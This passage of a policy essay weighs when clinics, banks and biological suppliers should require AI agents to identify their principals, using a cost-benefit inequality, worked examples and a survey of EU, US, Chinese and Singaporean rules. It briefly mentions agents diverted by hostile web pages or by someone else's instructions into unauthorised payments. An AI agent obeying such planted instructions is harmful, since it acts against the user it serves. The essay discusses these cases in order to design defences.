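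A service can start with the least intrusive measures. It can reverse the harm if it notices in time, cap it with a quota, or cover it with a deposit. Only the harm that remains can justify demanding a traceable person. For that remaining harm, the demand is worthwhile if

m × (t × B − w × F) > k.

Here m is the share of requests that turn out to be harmful, and t is the chance that a trace finds the person responsible. B is the value of finding that person, including the value of any deterrence. w is the chance that a trace names the wrong person, and F is the harm this does to them. k is the average burden on each visitor of having to be traceable, including the burden on those who can't get in.

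The subtraction matters because traces of abusive requests often lead to a stolen or rented credential. With the invented figures from the earlier example, a trace was right 17% of the time and wrong 83% of the time. Suppose finding whoever made a false booking is worth 60 and a false accusation costs the victim 20. Then

0.17 × 60 − 0.83 × 20 = −6.40.

Tracing would do more harm than good even if privacy were worth nothing. If the agent instead stole 50,000 and a false accusation costs 5,000, tracing has a net benefit of 4,350 per theft. With one theft in every 10,000 requests, that is 0.435 per request, so the demand is justified only if the average visitor loses less than that by being traceable.

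Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, least of all k. The inequality is still useful because it includes costs that a service would otherwise leave out.

### Four requests

| Request | Worst harm, and whether anyone can undo it | Would a quota or deposit contain it? | Would a trace arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | small, though nobody can recall a copy | a quota would | it would rarely help |
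| Book a scarce appointment | one empty slot, which the clinic can refill if it finds out early | yes | usually not |
| Move a large sum | the whole sum, recoverable while a bank still holds it | no, unless the deposit equals the sum | only if the bank delays the payment |
| Order hazardous biological material | possibly many deaths, which nobody can undo | no | no |

**Reading a public page.** The clinic should let any agent read its opening hours, and ask for an anonymous token if the server is overloaded. Publishers have a harder problem because, as Cloudflare notes, a website can't tell whether an agent is fetching an article for one reader or to train a model that millions will use. Tracing individual readers wouldn't solve this, but if the operator of a large crawler signed its requests, the publisher could negotiate with the company or block it.

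The worst case is a page that is less public than its owner thinks, like the one on the Medicare portal. If the clinic required identification to guard against undiscovered flaws, it would have to require it from everyone, since any page might have a flaw. An agent that exploits a flaw might also bypass the identity check. Fixing the portal or keeping patient files on a separate system protects patients better than requiring identification.

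When Thursday appointments are scarce, a clinic can limit each insured person to one anonymous booking, ask for confirmation on Wednesday, and release any slot that nobody confirms. Tracing the person behind a booking doesn't help the clinic refill the slot if the trace finishes the following week.

The clinic needs to know whom it is treating, but it can check the patient's identity when they arrive. If the agent had shown a traceable credential during its search, it would also have identified the patient to the eleven clinics they didn't choose.

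Some appointments are worth far more than 60. If a false booking takes the last place for urgent surgery, another patient may die. Hadfield and colleagues would presumably ask for identification here, but tracing the person later doesn't help the patient who lost the place. It would be better for staff to confirm such a booking by phone before holding the slot.

**Moving a large sum.** Suppose the patient tells an agent to pay 50,000 for residential treatment. The bank already knows the patient, so demanding a traceable person adds little to k. But it doesn't know whether the patient approved this payment or a hostile web page diverted the agent. The bank should ask for a delegation that names the recipient and the amount, and have the patient confirm both on a screen the agent doesn't control.

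The recipient of the money also matters. If a thief can empty the receiving account within an hour and a trace takes three days, the trace identifies a suspect but probably doesn't recover the 50,000. If the bank holds unusual payments for four days, the trace finishes before the money is released. The treatment centre needs to know only that the payment is good. The bank will learn from the recipient's name that its customer is probably in treatment, but bank transfers involved this loss of privacy before agents existed.

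Hadfield and colleagues suggest that an agent transferring a large sum might have to prove its authorisation or reveal its principal. They also warn that if agents can't easily use regulated payment systems, they may move to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and don't allow transactions to be reversed. A strict rule at banks could therefore leave fewer payments traceable.

A supplier of hazardous biological material has to verify the buyer before it ships anything, because one order may be enough to cause a disaster. A quota can't contain that harm, and no deposit would cover it. Tracing the buyer after a release may help prevent another one, but it doesn't undo the first.

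An anonymous credential could prove that the buyer works at a licensed laboratory, but a dishonest buyer could still order ten harmless-looking fragments from ten suppliers and assemble them. To notice this, the suppliers or a body they all trust must be able to link the orders. Linkability is therefore part of the reason to require identification here, although it is a drawback in other settings.

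The supplier should also contact the laboratory through a separate channel, because somebody may have stolen or rented the employee's credential. The supplier can take a week to check the buyer even if the agent places the order and shuts down after 90 seconds.

### When optional checks stop being optional

A proportionality rule works only if services follow it. Hadfield and colleagues describe verification in their proposal as optional, but they mean optional for the service. If a service requires verification, a principal whose agent deals with that service has no such choice.

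Suppose 10% of clinics demand identification, each deciding independently. An agent that contacts twelve clinics has about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of never being asked for identification. If 30% of clinics demand it, the chance falls to 1.4%. The patient can skip clinics that demand it, but will have fewer slots to choose from.

As more agents identify themselves, anonymity also looks more suspicious. Suppose there are 1,000 honest agents and 10 abusive ones, all anonymous, so about 1% of anonymous agents are abusive. If 900 of the honest agents start to show identification, only 110 anonymous agents remain, and about 9% of them are abusive. Clinics then have better grounds to refuse anonymous visitors, which pushes more honest people to identify themselves, even if no clinic intends this.

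The objection also applies to anonymous credentials. Cloudflare concedes, "Infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". The same kind of credential that now proves somebody solved a puzzle could later prove that they own an approved phone.

Cloudflare replies that websites already restrict access by blocking shared connections, demanding accounts and collecting details of people's devices, often without their knowledge. An explicit request for proof is at least visible, and a browser or an assistant can refuse it. Cloudflare would judge new systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. It says "we should stop" if only certain manufacturers' devices can get through.

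The comparison with existing gates is fair, but the test relies on companies that profit from the checks to restrain themselves. It also applies to the web as a whole, so an individual clinic can fail it without noticing. A legal limit would be more reliable. For example, a law could require services to offer a way to make low-stakes requests without identification, and to justify any demand for a name. Services would then have a reason not to copy the strictest services around them.

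### What the law already requires

European law comes closest to such a ceiling. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the clinic may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, so it would have trouble justifying a demand for passports from agents asking about free slots. Health data gets extra protection. The law generally still covers a record that replaces the patient's name with P-4471 if somebody can link it to the patient.

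The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires disclosure mostly to parties other than the services an agent uses. Providers must make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act also requires automatic logs and instructions for the organisations that use them. The logs could help an operator reconstruct what an agent did, but the Act doesn't require the agent to tell a clinic's booking page whom it is acting for.

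Since 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial nature in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply, and the law does not require naming the bot's principal.

Another state proposal could change whom a trace leads to. Hadfield and colleagues report that in July Delaware introduced a proposal for a new legal entity, the "Artificial Intelligence Company", similar to one before Argentina's Congress. Companies that humans own but agents run would give victims somebody to sue. But as Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge, the humans could also shift their liability to a company with few assets. A clinic could then trace an agent to its company and still recover nothing.

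### Guidance from China and Singapore

China has the most developed plans for identifying agents, but the main document is guidance. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued what Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls implementation guidelines. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials should "explore" registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities and hold information about their developers. They should also explore ways to make agents' behaviour traceable in "key application scenarios".

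The guidelines are somewhat stricter for riskier uses. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and may require official filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely on self-assessment and platforms' own rules. They also call for mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so a Chinese clinic may face binding requirements before a restaurant does.

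The national standard that *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported in June is also a guideline. It is meant to reduce costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. These documents are consistent with the statement by He and colleagues that registration in their system is voluntary.

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should extend identity management to agents so they can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. The framework is also voluntary and mainly covers how organisations control their own agents.

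### The American project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out its guidance. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues invited comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026 on questions including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to connect an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples, which companies would not have to follow.

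Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends giving each agent a long-lived identity and short-lived permissions, with a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. This is sensible for a company's own agents, but a long-lived identity that every clinic can see would give the patient's agent another P-4471. SpruceID also mentions identifiers that differ for each service, which would avoid this problem. The company sells the infrastructure for both approaches.

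Kotz reports for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law that two industry coalitions asked for records that distinguish what a human intended from what an agent did. Such records would help the bus driver whose agent followed somebody else's instructions.

Responses to a separate NIST request on agent security show similar support for identification. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Ericsson, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation among those that favour unique, verifiable identities for agents. Several of them would profit from the adoption of such identities. GoDaddy, for instance, sells domain names and proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. The responses are good evidence of what suppliers are ready to build, but they are unlikely to represent patients who would rather not be traceable.

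NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on the comments, says that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Like South, it warns against borrowed logins and reflexive approvals. It adds that consumer-facing services face a harder problem than companies with their own agents, because they have little or no control over a visiting agent's identity and may not be able to tell the agent from a human. Work on binding an agent's login to its user's identity is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

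PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) reported that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa.

A second NIST post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. By mid-November, NIST had released a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback on a rolling basis. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed a draft project description as a future step. (NIST now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", there to mean AI.) The project's first phase does not cover agents like the patient's, and the concept paper mentioned public-facing or individual agents only as a possibility for later phases. The clinic will therefore have to choose its own rule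 for now.
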